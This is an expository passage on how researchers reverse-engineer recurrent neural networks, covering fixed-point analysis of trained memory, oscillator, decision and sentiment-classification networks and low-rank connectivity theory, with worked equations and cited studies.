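The most complete example is a 3-bit memory. The network has three inputs and three outputs. Each input is zero except for occasional pulses of +1 or −1. Each output must show the sign of the last pulse on its own input and ignore the other two inputs, so the network must be able to store any of 2³ = 8 combinations of signs. Sussillo and Barak trained a randomly connected network of 1,000 units to do this. They ran it through the transitions between memories, drew 600 states from those runs, and searched for fixed points from each state with the inputs set to zero. The searches found 26 different fixed points.

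Eight of the points were attractors, one for each combination. Two had four unstable directions each, and states leaving them seemed to connect three of the memories, with no obvious use. The other 16 were saddles with one unstable direction and 999 stable ones. States released just to either side of such a saddle ran to different memories.

This suggests that a pulse flips a bit by pushing the state past a saddle. Sussillo and Barak tested the idea on the transition from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1) by raising the pulse size in small steps from 0 to 1. As the pulses grew, the state came closer to a saddle before falling back, until a large enough pulse sent it on to the new memory. The test covers only one transition. The result is partly what one should expect in any system with two attractors, since a slightly too weak pulse must leave the state close to the border between the basins, and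 states near a border often drift towards a saddle on it. But the test does link this saddle to this flip, which the list of fixed points alone could not do.

Training produced these saddles, and their arrangement is messier than one a person would build. A designer could build a 3-bit memory from three separate copies of the one-unit memory, and it would have 3³ = 27 fixed points: 8 attractors, 12 saddles with one unstable direction, 6 with two and 1 with three. The 12 saddles would match the 12 pairs of memories that differ in a single bit. The trained network has the same eight memories but more saddles, with more than one between some pairs. It also has a point with four unstable directions, which can't exist in a network of three units.

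Even so, eight attractors separated by saddles is a very short description of a network of a thousand units. Sussillo and Barak deliberately chose simple tasks, and they say it remains to be seen whether the method helps with harder ones.

### Fifty-one sine waves

Fixed points seem less promising for a network whose state keeps changing. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 200 units to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, from 0.1 to 0.6 radians per unit of time. A constant input set the frequency. Each input value gives the network different dynamics, so they searched for fixed points separately with the input held at each of the 51 values.

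Every oscillation had a fixed point in the middle of its loop, with two unstable directions and 198 stable ones. The unstable directions corresponded to a pair of complex eigenvalues, whose imaginary part gives how fast nearby states rotate around the point. This speed closely matched the target frequency in all 51 cases.

The loops lie far from the fixed points, so the linear approximation was not guaranteed to hold there. Sussillo and Barak found that along every loop the linear term was at least twice as large as the quadratic one. The linear approximation can't explain the size of the waves, though, because a linear system with these eigenvalues would produce oscillations that keep growing, so the bend in the tanh curves must stop the growth.

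### Motion or colour

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) brought the method to neuroscience in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*. They trained two macaque monkeys to judge either the main direction of motion or the main colour of a patch of moving coloured dots. A cue indicated which property to judge, and the monkeys answered by moving their eyes to one of two targets. Both learned to base their choice on the relevant property and mostly ignore the other.

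Mante and colleagues recorded from the area that makes the decision, in the prefrontal cortex, and analysed 388 responses from single neurons and 1,014 from small groups. The recordings fitted badly with the explanation that the brain filters out the irrelevant property before it reaches this area. In one monkey, strong irrelevant motion moved the population's activity further than moderate relevant motion did, yet it had almost no effect on the choice. The recordings also counted against two other explanations, in which the cue changes either the pattern of activity that represents motion or the pattern that represents the choice. For colour, the second monkey's data were unclear.

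Mante and colleagues then trained a recurrent network on a similar task. The network received noisy motion and colour signals, both at full strength in either context, and a separate signal indicating the context. They explain its mechanism with an approximate line attractor, along which the network accumulates evidence for either choice, and a "selection vector", which determines how far each input finally moves the network's state along that line.

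A linear network with three units shows how the same input can count in one context and not in another:

h₁(new) = h₁ + a h₂ + b h₃

h₂(new) = 0.5 h₂ + motion

h₃(new) = 0.5 h₃ + colour

The first unit, h₁, stores the evidence. A motion pulse of size 1 sets h₂ to 1, and h₂ fades through 0.5, 0.25 and so on. As it fades, it adds a, then 0.5a, then 0.25a and so on to h₁, for a total of 2a. A colour pulse adds 2b in the same way. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, a motion pulse changes the stored evidence by 1 and a colour pulse doesn't change it. Swapping a and b reverses this. In either context, both pulses reach the same units at full strength, and the line of fixed points doesn't move. The selection vector is (1, 2a, 2b), which lists how much a push of size 1 on each unit eventually adds to the evidence.

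A trained nonlinear network can switch between the two settings without changing its weights. Vyas, Golub and colleagues (2020) explain in *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* that a constant or slowly changing input can move the state to a region where the Jacobian is different. The context signal can therefore change the effective a and b by moving the state to where the units' curves have different slopes.

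It is less clear that the monkeys' brains work this way. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted linear models directly to the monkeys' prefrontal responses. Two mechanisms performed equally well, one in which the recurrent dynamics changed with the context and one in which the context subtly changed the inputs. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* also reports an argument, from work on rats, that existing recordings can't distinguish a change in the selection vector from a change in the sensory input. The trained network gave neuroscientists a mechanism worth testing, but it doesn't show that the brain uses that mechanism. Researchers can settle such questions in the network itself because they can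 compute its Jacobian at any state.

### What the search can miss

A search that starts from states the network visits will mostly find fixed points near those states and can miss others. For example, the list of 26 fixed points for the 3-bit network can't be complete. The network's equations have no constant offsets, and tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), so with no input, reversing the sign of every unit in a fixed point gives another fixed point. Only the fixed point with every unit at zero is unchanged by this reversal. The rest come in pairs, so the total must be odd.

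The Poincaré–Hopf theorem, from topology, implies that the search missed at least seven fixed points. In a network of this kind, if no eigenvalue is exactly zero, the fixed points with an even number of unstable directions must outnumber those with an odd number by exactly one. Three separate one-bit memories satisfy this rule, with 14 even points and 13 odd ones. The search found 10 even points and 16 odd ones, but 16 odd points require at least 17 even ones.

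The missing points probably lie away from the paths the network takes during the task. If so, they hardly matter for explaining how it stores three bits, but they could matter if an unusual input pushed the state near them. Hendrycks and Hiscott's worry about explanations that leave out rare cases therefore applies even to this small network and its artificial task.

The method also assumes that the input stays constant, since a fixed point for one input need not exist for the next. This causes little trouble for brief pulses with long gaps, but text or video changes at every step. Sussillo and Barak left changing inputs as a possible extension. Vyas and colleagues write the approximation with an added term for the input:

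d(δx)/dt = A δx + B δu

Here δx and δu are small departures from a chosen state and input, and the matrices A and B depend on that choice. The linear approximation works for small changes in the input but may not work for large ones. It can still work on language, and the best-known example is the line attractors in networks that classify the sentiment of reviews.

Finally, a set of accurate local pictures may not add up to an accurate global one. Vyas and colleagues illustrate this with the Duffing oscillator, a system from physics. A simple version, with position p and velocity v, is

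dp/dt = v, dv/dt = p − p³

The system has fixed points at p = −1, 0 and 1, all with v = 0. The point at p = 0 is a saddle, and states near either of the other two circle that point. A state that starts at p = 0 with v = 1 circles all three points, reaching about p = ±1.65. No linear approximation at a fixed point describes this path, so a researcher who knew only the three points and their eigenvalues would have no reason to expect it.

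### A network that runs on noise

A hidden Markov model is a random process with a few latent states. At each step it may switch to another latent state, and it emits a symbol with probabilities that depend on its current state. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained vanilla recurrent networks of 50 to 200 units to imitate such models. The simplest model had two latent states, with a 5% chance of switching at each step. The networks received only random noise as input and had to turn it into sequences with the same statistics as the hidden Markov model's.

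Torre and colleagues found that without noise the network's state always settled at a single fixed point, although one would expect an attractor for each latent state based on the 3-bit memory. A researcher who searched for fixed points with the input at zero, as for the 3-bit memory, might conclude that the network could not store anything.

When the noise is on, the state travels round a closed loop. It moves slowly through regions that each favour a different output symbol, and crosses quickly from one to the next. Torre and colleagues divided the loop according to the average number of steps before the favoured symbol changed. The average was more than 8 steps in the slow regions, 2 to 8 in the "kick zones" just beyond them, and fewer than 2 in the crossings. They also restarted the network many times from the same state with different noise. Runs that began in a slow region spread apart,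 while runs that began in a crossing stayed close together. So the timing of a switch is random, but once a switch begins, it proceeds in much the same way each time.

In the network trained on two latent states, six units start the switches, three for each direction. These "kick neurons" are ReLU units that stay silent in the slow regions because their total input is well below zero. In a kick zone, their total input is close to zero, so a little more noise can activate them. Two larger groups, comprising about 70 units, accumulate the noise and pass it on. When Torre and colleagues silenced the kick neurons, or cut off the noise to the group that drives them, the state stayed trapped in its slow region. Doubling either the kick neurons' activity or that noise made the state overshoot. The same changes to the noise reaching other units left the switching intact, so these experiments are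 better evidence of cause than a map of the dynamics alone.

Torre and colleagues say that linearising around fixed points gives limited insight into these networks. Local linear analysis is still useful at other states. They computed Jacobians at states all round the loop and found the most unstable directions in the kick zones. For richer hidden Markov models, with three fully connected latent states or four in a cycle, the networks combined several loops of the same kind.

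### Networks that choose their own inputs

A network that plays a game affects what it sees next, so nobody can analyse its inputs separately from its behaviour. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies recurrent policies, which are networks that choose an action at each step from their latest observation and their hidden state. Some navigated a random maze on a 10 × 10 grid while seeing only the 3 × 3 block of squares around them. Others played simple video games. Whenever an agent reached the goal, it returned to the start but kept its hidden state, so it could use what it had learned on earlier attempts.

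After a few attempts, an agent usually settles on one route, and its hidden state then follows the same closed loop on every attempt. Li and colleagues identify these loops as limit cycles, isolated closed paths to which nearby states return, and found them in vanilla recurrent networks, GRUs and Mamba models. The network and the maze produce the cycle together, because the hidden state determines the action, the action determines the next view, and the view helps determine the next hidden state.

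Fixed points still have a place in this analysis, but for a whole attempt instead of a single step. If an attempt takes T steps and Fₜ is the update with the input at step t, then

S = F_T ∘ … ∘ F₂ ∘ F₁

maps the hidden state at the start of one attempt to the hidden state at the start of the next. A fixed point of S is a state that the network returns to after every attempt. If each step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most λ, with λ below 1, then S multiplies it by at most λᵀ. For λ = 0.95 and 50 steps that is about 0.08. A standard theorem then guarantees exactly one such fixed point in the region where this holds, and every other state in the region converges to its cycle.

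Li and colleagues checked the condition for a GRU in a maze by computing eigenvalues at 50 states along its loop, and all had negative real parts. This is not enough for the theorem, because the calculation leaves out the inputs, and a sequence of matrices can make a displacement grow even if each matrix alone would eventually shrink it. More direct evidence comes from pairs of runs that started in almost the same state, which drew together in trained networks and moved apart in random ones. Li and colleagues also disturbed the hidden states, which returned to the loop, usually quickly. Recovery took much longer in two of the games, Bossfight and Bigfish, where enemies or prey keep moving and the observations repeat less regularly.

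The maze sends the agent back to the start again and again, but this repetition alone doesn't explain the network's loops. To test this, Li and colleagues recorded the observations from one successful route and replayed them to a trained network from 100,000 random hidden states. Most of the stable loops that resulted produced the wrong actions, which in a real maze would have led to different observations and broken the loop.

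Similar routes also have loops close together among the possible hidden states. Li and colleagues found the directions in the hidden state that correlated best with the agent's route. They then set an agent's state to the right values along those directions and randomised it along all the others. The agent typically settled on its best route after about 50 steps instead of 250. When they randomised only the correlated directions, the advantage disappeared.

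These findings describe an agent that already knows its maze. Using the first few attempts to find a route is harder, and Li and colleagues leave that phase to future work. They also studied only tasks with repeated attempts, and they expect policies for continuous tasks may settle at fixed points or behave chaotically instead.

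## What have recurrent networks learned when they read text?

Text is harder to study than pulses or mazes, because the input changes at every step and nobody designed the rule behind it. The first researchers to look inside networks that read text searched for, and found, a few single units whose activity had an obvious meaning. They did not search for fixed points.

### Units with an obvious meaning

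Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the source code of the Linux operating system. One memory cell's value started high on each line and fell with every character until the line break, so it measured the length of the line. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks, inside comments, or inside the parentheses after an "if". Training propagated errors back through only 100 characters, but the quotation cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230. Karpathy and colleagues think the cell developed on shorter quotations and then generalised. This is plausible because a stable memory, once learned, works for any length of time.

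The LSTMs also predicted better than a model that used only the previous 20 characters, especially for characters that depend on distant context. So they were using some form of long memory, but this doesn't prove that any particular cell affected the output. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, tested one unit directly. Their network, an LSTM variant with 4,096 units, spent a month learning to predict the next byte (usually one character) of 82 million Amazon reviews, without sentiment labels. One unit still separated favourable from unfavourable film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that used all 4,096. Radford and colleagues then had the network generate reviews with this unit held at a fixed value. The reviews were favourable at +1 and unfavourable at −1, although the unfavourable ones sometimes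 included a positive sentence.

The most detailed study of single units, *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019), examined how an LSTM trained to predict the next word of Wikipedia articles makes verbs agree with their subjects. This is harder when a noun of the other number comes in between, as in "the boy near the cars greets". Lakretz and colleagues set each of the network's 1,300 units (two layers of 650) to zero in turn and checked how often it still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. In the harder sentences, only zeroing unit 776 or unit 988 consistently reduced accuracy to around 50%, the level of guessing.

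| Example | All units | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |

The figures are percentages, and a dash means a fall of less than 10%. Unit 776 keeps track of plural subjects and unit 988 of singular ones. The gates of unit 988 behave much as textbooks describe. Its input gate opens for a singular subject and then closes, so "cars" can't overwrite "boy". Its forget gate stays near 1 until the verb, and its output gate opens just before the verb. The timing seems to come partly from unit 1150, which has strong connections to the number units. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*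 (2020), a follow-up by Lakretz and co-authors, reports that one such "syntax" unit tracked the span from main subject to main verb across various sentence constructions.

### Why most units resist this reading

Units with a readable meaning are exceptions. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) plotted the activity of every unit in an LSTM as the network read reviews, and the curves looked impossible to interpret. The paper also cites evidence that readable units matter no more to a network's performance than the others do. An explanation built only from the readable units may therefore leave out most of the computation.

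The grammar network illustrates one reason. In short sentences such as "the boy greets", removing any single unit did little harm, because other units also carry the subject's number for a few words. Lakretz and colleagues could read the number from the rest of the network with a linear classifier. But the classifier gave the wrong answer by the time the network reached "cars", because these other units track only the latest noun. Removing one unit at a time could not have revealed this shared code, just as deleting one unit from the 100-unit memory hardly disturbs the bit it stores.

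A single unit is more likely to have a readable meaning in an LSTM than in a vanilla network. Each LSTM memory cell carries its own value forward, controlled by its own gate, whereas the matrix W in a vanilla network mixes the units at every step. But training doesn't require an LSTM to keep one quantity in one cell.

### A line that adds up sentiment

Maheswaranathan and colleagues studied the hidden state as a whole. They trained LSTMs, GRUs, vanilla recurrent networks and update-gate networks (a gated design simpler than the GRU) to judge whether a review was favourable. They used 500,000 reviews from Yelp, 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, and 11,855 sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Their main example is an LSTM trained on the Yelp reviews.

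They first measured how the hidden state varied as the trained network read 1,000 test reviews. Two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance. In an untrained network reading the same reviews, the variance was spread over many more directions, so the concentration came from training.

They then searched for fixed points with the input at zero and found about 500 approximate ones for each architecture. The points lay along a thin curve aligned with the output weights. With no further input, the state almost stopped changing within a few steps. The network therefore has something close to a line attractor, with unfavourable reviews towards one end and favourable ones towards the other.

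Words move the state along this line. Near a fixed point, the lasting effect of a word x on the state k words later is approximately

λᵏ (ℓ · Jx) r

Here J is the Jacobian for the input, which gives the effect of a small change in the input on the next state, so Jx is the word's immediate effect on the state. The vector ℓ is a selection vector like the one Mante and colleagues used, and ℓ · Jx is a single number that measures the lasting part of that effect. The state moves by that amount in the direction r, along the line. The eigenvalue λ is the fraction of the movement that remains after each further word.

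ℓ · Jx had opposite signs for positive and negative words and was close to zero for neutral words. This was true at fixed points all along the line, so a word has a similar effect whatever the state before it. In effect, the network scores each word and adds up the scores.

Adding up works only if the effect of early words survives to the end. The slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 words, the next two had time constants of about 100, and the others faded faster. An average Yelp review has about 175 words, and over that distance

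e^(−175/1000) ≈ 0.84 and e^(−175/100) ≈ 0.17

The slowest mode keeps about 84% of an opening word's effect, while the next two keep about 17%. A mode with a time constant of 10 words would keep less than a ten-millionth. A verdict in the first sentence can therefore count nearly as much as one in the last sentence, but only through the movement it causes along the line.

Linear approximations predict the network's state much better over one step than over a whole review. Maheswaranathan and colleagues predicted each next state from the network's true current state, using the linear system for the nearest fixed point, with an error of about 10%. That error is relative to the size of the state rather than the distance it moved, and most words barely move the state, so the predictions are less precise than they sound. Over many steps the errors accumulated, and the linearised network classified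 reviews much less accurately than the original. Yet a linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM. The task therefore hardly needs a nonlinear network, and the errors probably come from using linear systems to approximate one that is nonlinear.

Nearly every combination of architecture and data gave the same picture. One exception was a vanilla network trained on Yelp, whose state oscillated.

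### How a network reads "not bad"

A sum of word scores is the same in any order, but word order sometimes matters in a review. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, shuffled the words of Yelp reviews and found that a trained GRU's accuracy fell by about 4%, close to that of a bag-of-words model, which gives each word a fixed score and ignores order. The line attractor alone can't explain this loss of accuracy.

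They first looked for the missing mechanism in a network trained on an invented language, in which "extremely" doubled the next word's score and "not" reversed the scores of the next four words. Words like "good" and "bad" moved the network's state along the line, while "extremely" and "not" pushed it off the line. The Jacobian J has different entries there, so the same word moves the state differently along the line. "Good" moved the state by +1 when it was on the line, by +2 after "extremely", and by −1 after "not". The state stayed off the line for one word after "extremely" and for four after "not".

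Nobody had marked the modifiers in the real reviews, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo searched for them. For each of the 10,000 most common words, they measured how much reading the word changed J. Words such as "not", "never", "very" and "definitely" produced large changes. So did "zero" and "five", which reviewers use in phrases such as "zero stars" and "five stars".

Two directions, both perpendicular to the line, accounted for about 96% of the variance among the states that followed modifiers. A push along one direction faded with an average time constant of 2.6 words, and a push along the other faded with an average time constant of 4.3 words. After four words, 21% of the faster-fading effect and 39% of the slower one remain. After ten words, 2% and 10% remain. This range agrees with human annotators' estimates of how far a negation reaches. The words "zero" and "five" push the state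 only in the faster-fading direction, as expected if they mainly affect the next word.

To test whether the state's component in this plane causes the network's response to modifiers, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed it at every step. The network stopped responding to modifiers but continued to add up ordinary words. Removing a random set of directions instead made almost no difference. They also found, unexpectedly, that the network's starting state lies well off the line, where it affects the opening words of every review as "extremely" would. When they cancelled this effect, the network gave 68 fewer correct answers on the test set, a drop of 0.17%.

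They then wrote the mechanism out as a separate model. It gives each word a score and adds further scores that apply after any of 400 modifiers and fade exponentially. It makes similar adjustments for the beginning and end of a review. On Yelp reviews it was 95.63% accurate, compared with 93.57% for a plain bag of words and 95.84% for the GRU, so it recovered about 90% of the GRU's advantage. This is strong evidence that the description captures most of what made the GRU better, but weaker evidence that the two models work alike on each review, since with error rates of 4.4% and 4.2% they could disagree on as many as 8.5% of reviews.

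The written-out model resembles the telephone directory from the debate over compression. Its procedure takes only a few lines to state, but it also requires scores for the words in a 90,000-word vocabulary.

The vanilla network had no clear plane for modifiers, and it was less accurate, at 92.96%, than the bag-of-words model. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo suspect that training failed to find the mechanism, because a vanilla network could implement it in principle.

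### More than two classes

To classify a text as favourable or unfavourable, a network needs only one running total. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, studied tasks with more than two classes. Suppose a news article contains five words typical of sport, three typical of business and one typical of science. The network has to pick the largest total, so adding the same amount to all three would not change its choice. Subtracting the average leaves 2, 0 and −2. Differences from the average always sum to zero, so any two of them determine the third. The network therefore needs to store two numbers for three classes, and N − 1 numbers for N classes.

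The trained networks stored about that many. For three classes of news, the approximate fixed points formed a flat, roughly equilateral triangle with a class at each corner, and for four classes they formed a tetrahedron. These shapes are called simplexes. In invented languages with N classes, for N up to ten, N − 1 directions accounted for more than 95% of the variance.

When the network predicted star ratings, its fixed points formed a plane rather than a line from one star to five. One direction roughly corresponded to how favourable a word is and the other to how strong it is, so the network could treat "okay" as evidence for three stars instead of ignoring it. When a text could carry either, both or neither of two emotion labels, the network needed a separate total for each, so it used a two-dimensional surface. In the invented version of the task, this surface was a square.

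Aitken and colleagues could predict the number of these dimensions from the data. They counted how often each word appeared in each class and calculated how many directions were needed to describe nearly all the variation in the counts. The result matched the networks, but a strong penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions, and the emotion data matched the invented version only after the researchers balanced the labels.

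More recent work has found cases that fit the N − 1 rule less well. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, trained small networks to sort commands for a voice assistant into seven intents, such as playing music or asking about the weather. The rule predicts six dimensions, but GRUs and vanilla networks with 20 units used four, and LSTMs used five. Overlapping vocabulary could explain a number below six, but not why the number also changed with the type of network and the size of its layers, because the word counts were the same for all of them.

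Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues also found a few separate fixed points instead of a continuous surface. One GRU with 16 units had three attractors and four saddles, so unless the search missed some, there wasn't a separate attractor for each of the seven intents. The states at the ends of the commands still formed seven tight clusters. Separate attractors may be unnecessary because these commands are short, so the state doesn't have to stay in place for 175 words.

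Their other data set consists of questions about air travel, about 74% of which belong to a single intent, "flight". A GRU classified 93.7% of the test questions correctly, but most of the rare intents merged into one crowded region of the state space. The training set had only six questions about meals, and the network classified none of the six in the test set correctly. It classified only two of the eight questions about flight numbers correctly, but for a different reason. These questions formed a fairly distinct cluster, but the output weights for that intent did not point towards it. The numbers are too small to establish much, but the distinction could be useful to an engineer, because retraining the output weights might fix the problem with flight numbers but probably not the one with meals.

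### Did an easy task produce an easy mechanism?

All the networks in this line of work sort texts into classes, and counting words is already a good way to do that. The table uses the test accuracies that Maheswaranathan and colleagues report for sentiment. It gives the bag-of-words model's accuracy in per cent, then each network's lead over that model in percentage points, with a minus sign where the network did worse:

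| Data | Bag of words | Vanilla | Update-gate | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 93.37 | −0.41 | +2.30 | +2.47 | +1.68 |
| IMDB | 88.53 | −1.45 | −0.57 | −1.67 | −1.60 |
| Stanford Sentiment | 79.74 | −1.65 | −2.00 | +0.51 | +0.35 |

Only five of the twelve recurrent networks beat the bag-of-words model, and none did on IMDB. If counting words solves a task about as well as any other method the network can learn, training will probably produce a network that counts words. Any such network needs a direction in which its state keeps its value, so that it can store the count. The line attractor may therefore be due more to the reviews than to the way recurrent networks work.

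The recurrent networks show their clearest advantage on Yelp, where the gated ones gained about two percentage points and the modifier mechanism explains most of the GRU's gain. But even this advantage seems to depend mainly on short phrases. Radford and colleagues report 95.64% on Yelp for a linear classifier that scores phrases of up to five words, almost matching the GRU.

The objection limits what the result implies for harder tasks, since judging sentiment seems to be one of the simple domains that Lillicrap and Kording already concede, even though the reviews are in ordinary language. But it does not make the explanation wrong. The networks could have solved the task in a way that nobody could follow, but they didn't. The shuffling test also showed that the first account was incomplete, and the same kind of analysis then explained most of what was missing.

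Predicting the next word is much more complicated. Aitken and colleagues say that adding up evidence cannot by itself solve language modelling or translation, though it may be part of the solution. Lakretz and colleagues studied a language model, but their explanation covers only one rule of English grammar and a few of the model's 1,300 units.

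## Can the computation be read from the connection weights?

Researchers found most of the mechanisms in the last two sections by searching trained networks for fixed points. Neuroscientists have also developed a theory for deriving a network's behaviour from its connection weights, provided that the weight matrix has a simple enough structure.

### One equation for a whole network

The simplest structure is a matrix of rank one, in which every row is a multiple of every other row. Two lists of numbers, m and n, with one entry per unit, then determine all the connections:

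Jᵢⱼ = mᵢ nⱼ / N

Here Jᵢⱼ is the connection from unit j to unit i, and N is the number of units. A network of 1,000 units has a million connections, but only 2,000 numbers determine them. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, analysed networks whose matrix is the sum of a low-rank part like this and a random part. Without the random part, and with no input, the total xᵢ arriving at unit i follows

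dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + mᵢ × (1/N) Σⱼ nⱼ tanh(xⱼ)

The sum over j is the same for every unit, so the connections can push the state only along the direction m. Any part of the state in another direction receives nothing and decays because of the term −xᵢ. What remains is xᵢ = κmᵢ, where the number κ measures how far the state is along m. Substituting this and dividing by mᵢ gives

dκ/dt = −κ + (1/N) Σᵢ nᵢ tanh(mᵢκ)

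One equation has replaced N. Anyone can plot its right-hand side against κ and find the fixed points where the curve crosses zero.

If every mᵢ is 1 and every nᵢ is 2, the equation becomes dκ/dt = −κ + 2 tanh κ. The network rests at κ = ±1.915, where each unit's output, tanh κ, is ±0.9575, as in the one-unit memory with w = 2. If the network updates in steps, each step replaces κ with 2 tanh κ, so it replaces the output h = tanh κ with tanh(2h), which is the one-unit rule. With N = 100, every connection is 0.02, so this is the 100-unit memory from the first section.

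The theory also explains the version of that memory with half the units' signs reversed. Reversing a unit changes the sign of both mᵢ and nᵢ, and the changes cancel in nᵢ tanh(mᵢκ). A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, recovers m and n from the 10,000 scrambled entries without information about which units were reversed.

For small κ, tanh(mᵢκ) is close to mᵢκ, and the equation reduces to

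dκ/dt ≈ (overlap − 1) κ, with overlap = (1/N) Σᵢ mᵢnᵢ

If the overlap is above 1, activity grows away from zero until the network reaches one of two opposite resting states. Suppose every mᵢ is still 1, but nᵢ is 2 for half the units and −2 for the other half. Every connection is still 0.02 in size, but the overlap is 0, so all activity fades and the network stores nothing. A reader couldn't distinguish this network from the one that stores a memory by looking at any single connection.

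The vector n determines which input patterns the network responds to, and m determines the direction of the response. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic used this to design networks without training them. To make a network respond to stimulus A and ignore stimulus B, they set n equal to A's input pattern and m equal to the output weights. The patterns are random, so in a large network B's pattern is almost perpendicular to n and hardly changes κ. A rank-two network was enough for a task modelled on the monkeys' choice between motion and colour, where a context cue raises the threshold that the irrelevant feature would have to cross.

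### More variables and more kinds of unit

A matrix of rank R is a sum of R such patterns, and the network then has R variables, κ₁ to κ_R. *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* (Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues, 2020) shows that the R equations are exact for a network of any size, and that the rank alone does not determine how complicated the behaviour can be.

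That depends on how many populations the units form. A population is a group of units whose entries in m and n come from the same bell-shaped distribution. A large network with one population centred on zero can have at most two stable fixed points, whatever its rank. (It can also have a stable loop, or a continuous set of resting states in special cases.) This is because all the units share the same average slope on the tanh curve, which falls as activity grows. The strongest pattern lowers the slope until the weaker patterns can't sustain themselves. The 3-bit memory needs eight attractors, so a single population of this kind could not produce it.

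Two populations can already do more with a single variable. Suppose half the units have m = 5 and n = −2, and the other half have m = 0.5 and n = 10. Then

dκ/dt = −κ − tanh(5κ) + 5 tanh(κ/2)

When κ is near 0, the first group dominates and pushes it back to 0. By κ = 1, the first group has reached the flat part of its curve, and the second group pushes κ up to about 3.78. The network has three stable states, 0 and ±3.78, with boundaries between them near ±0.71. This is a simplified version of a mechanism that Beiran and colleagues describe.

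Populations also help a network change its behaviour with context. An input that pushes one population onto the flat part of the curve weakens that population's effect on the κ variables and leaves the others' effects intact. Experiments in 2022 suggest that some tasks need more than one population. For a task like the monkeys', neuroscientists fitted a distribution to a trained network's connections and drew new networks from it. The new networks succeeded when the distribution had two populations but performed poorly when it had only one, even after they raised the rank and retrained the distribution.

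Beiran and colleagues prove that a rank-R network with enough populations can approximate any system of R variables over a limited range. The proof doesn't give the number of populations or a way to find them. The result also means low rank doesn't guarantee simple behaviour, since three variables are enough for chaos. A researcher can plot one variable on a line and two on a plane, but a system of ten variables might need almost as much analysis as the original network.

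### How well does the theory fit trained networks?

The connection matrix of a trained network rarely has exactly low rank, but keeping only the largest components of a singular value decomposition gives a low-rank approximation of any matrix. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic propose a working hypothesis for reverse-engineering networks, which is that this low-rank structure determines a network's dynamics and computation.

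An approximation can be close to the original matrix and still fail to reproduce what the network does. For example, a matrix might have two patterns. The larger one, with strength 3, has an overlap of 0 and stores nothing, and the smaller one, with strength 1.5, has an overlap of 1.5 and stores one bit. The best rank-one approximation keeps only the larger pattern and loses that bit. Researchers therefore have to check that the simplified network still does the task.

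The 2022 experiments included a check of this kind on networks trained with no limit on rank. The researchers subtracted each network's starting weights from its trained weights, kept the largest patterns in the difference and added them back to the starting weights. They then replaced the entries of those patterns with random values with the same overall statistics. These rebuilt networks were closer to the originals when training had started from weak random weights. When the starting weights are strong, the changes made by training are partly correlated with them, and the random replacement destroys that correlation. The original theory has the same limitation, because it assumes the structured and random parts are independent.

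Training sometimes needs very little structure. *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* (2023) reports that a rank-one matrix was enough for its task.

Counting the exact rank can also mislead. Herbert and Ostojic (2022), in *The impact of sparsity in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, removed connections at random, because most pairs of cells in the cortex have no direct connection. The resulting matrix has full rank, but a few eigenvalues still lie outside the cluster formed by the rest. For example, deleting a random half of the connections in the 100-unit memory and doubling the others almost certainly raises the rank from 1 to about 100. One eigenvalue stays near 2 and most of the others lie within about 0.2 of zero, so the network still has one important pattern despite its high rank.

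### What the wiring alone can reveal

A wiring diagram records which connections exist but not their weights. In *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, Talpir and Schneidman (2026) tested how much such a diagram reveals about a network's abilities. They took every possible wiring of three or four units, without connections from a unit to itself, and trained each to compute every function with one binary input per unit and a single binary output. For four units there are 4,096 wirings and 65,536 functions. Each network started from the input, ran for three steps and gave its answer through a separate output unit.

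Most wirings learned only a few functions perfectly. Loops of two or three units greatly improved performance, and some sparse wirings with such loops outperformed denser ones without them. Units with no outgoing connection to the rest of the network lowered performance. A small set of structural statistics predicted performance accurately. Short loops also helped in larger networks, where Talpir and Schneidman could test only a sample of wirings and functions.

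The advantage of short loops may depend partly on the running time, because a signal can't travel around a four-unit loop in three steps. Talpir and Schneidman report only a preliminary analysis of other running times. Some networks may also have failed because of their training rather than their wiring, though Talpir and Schneidman gave each pair of wiring and function ten random starts. The wiring predicts what a network could learn, but two networks with the same wiring may have learned different functions.

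### Noise and asymmetry

Noise in real brains makes it harder to infer connections from activity. *Stochastic activity in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (Mastrogiuseppe, Carmona and Machens, 2025) finds that activity stays within a few dimensions only if the noisy input does. If each unit of the 100-unit memory received its own independent noise, the state would vary in all 100 directions, even though the connections act along only one.

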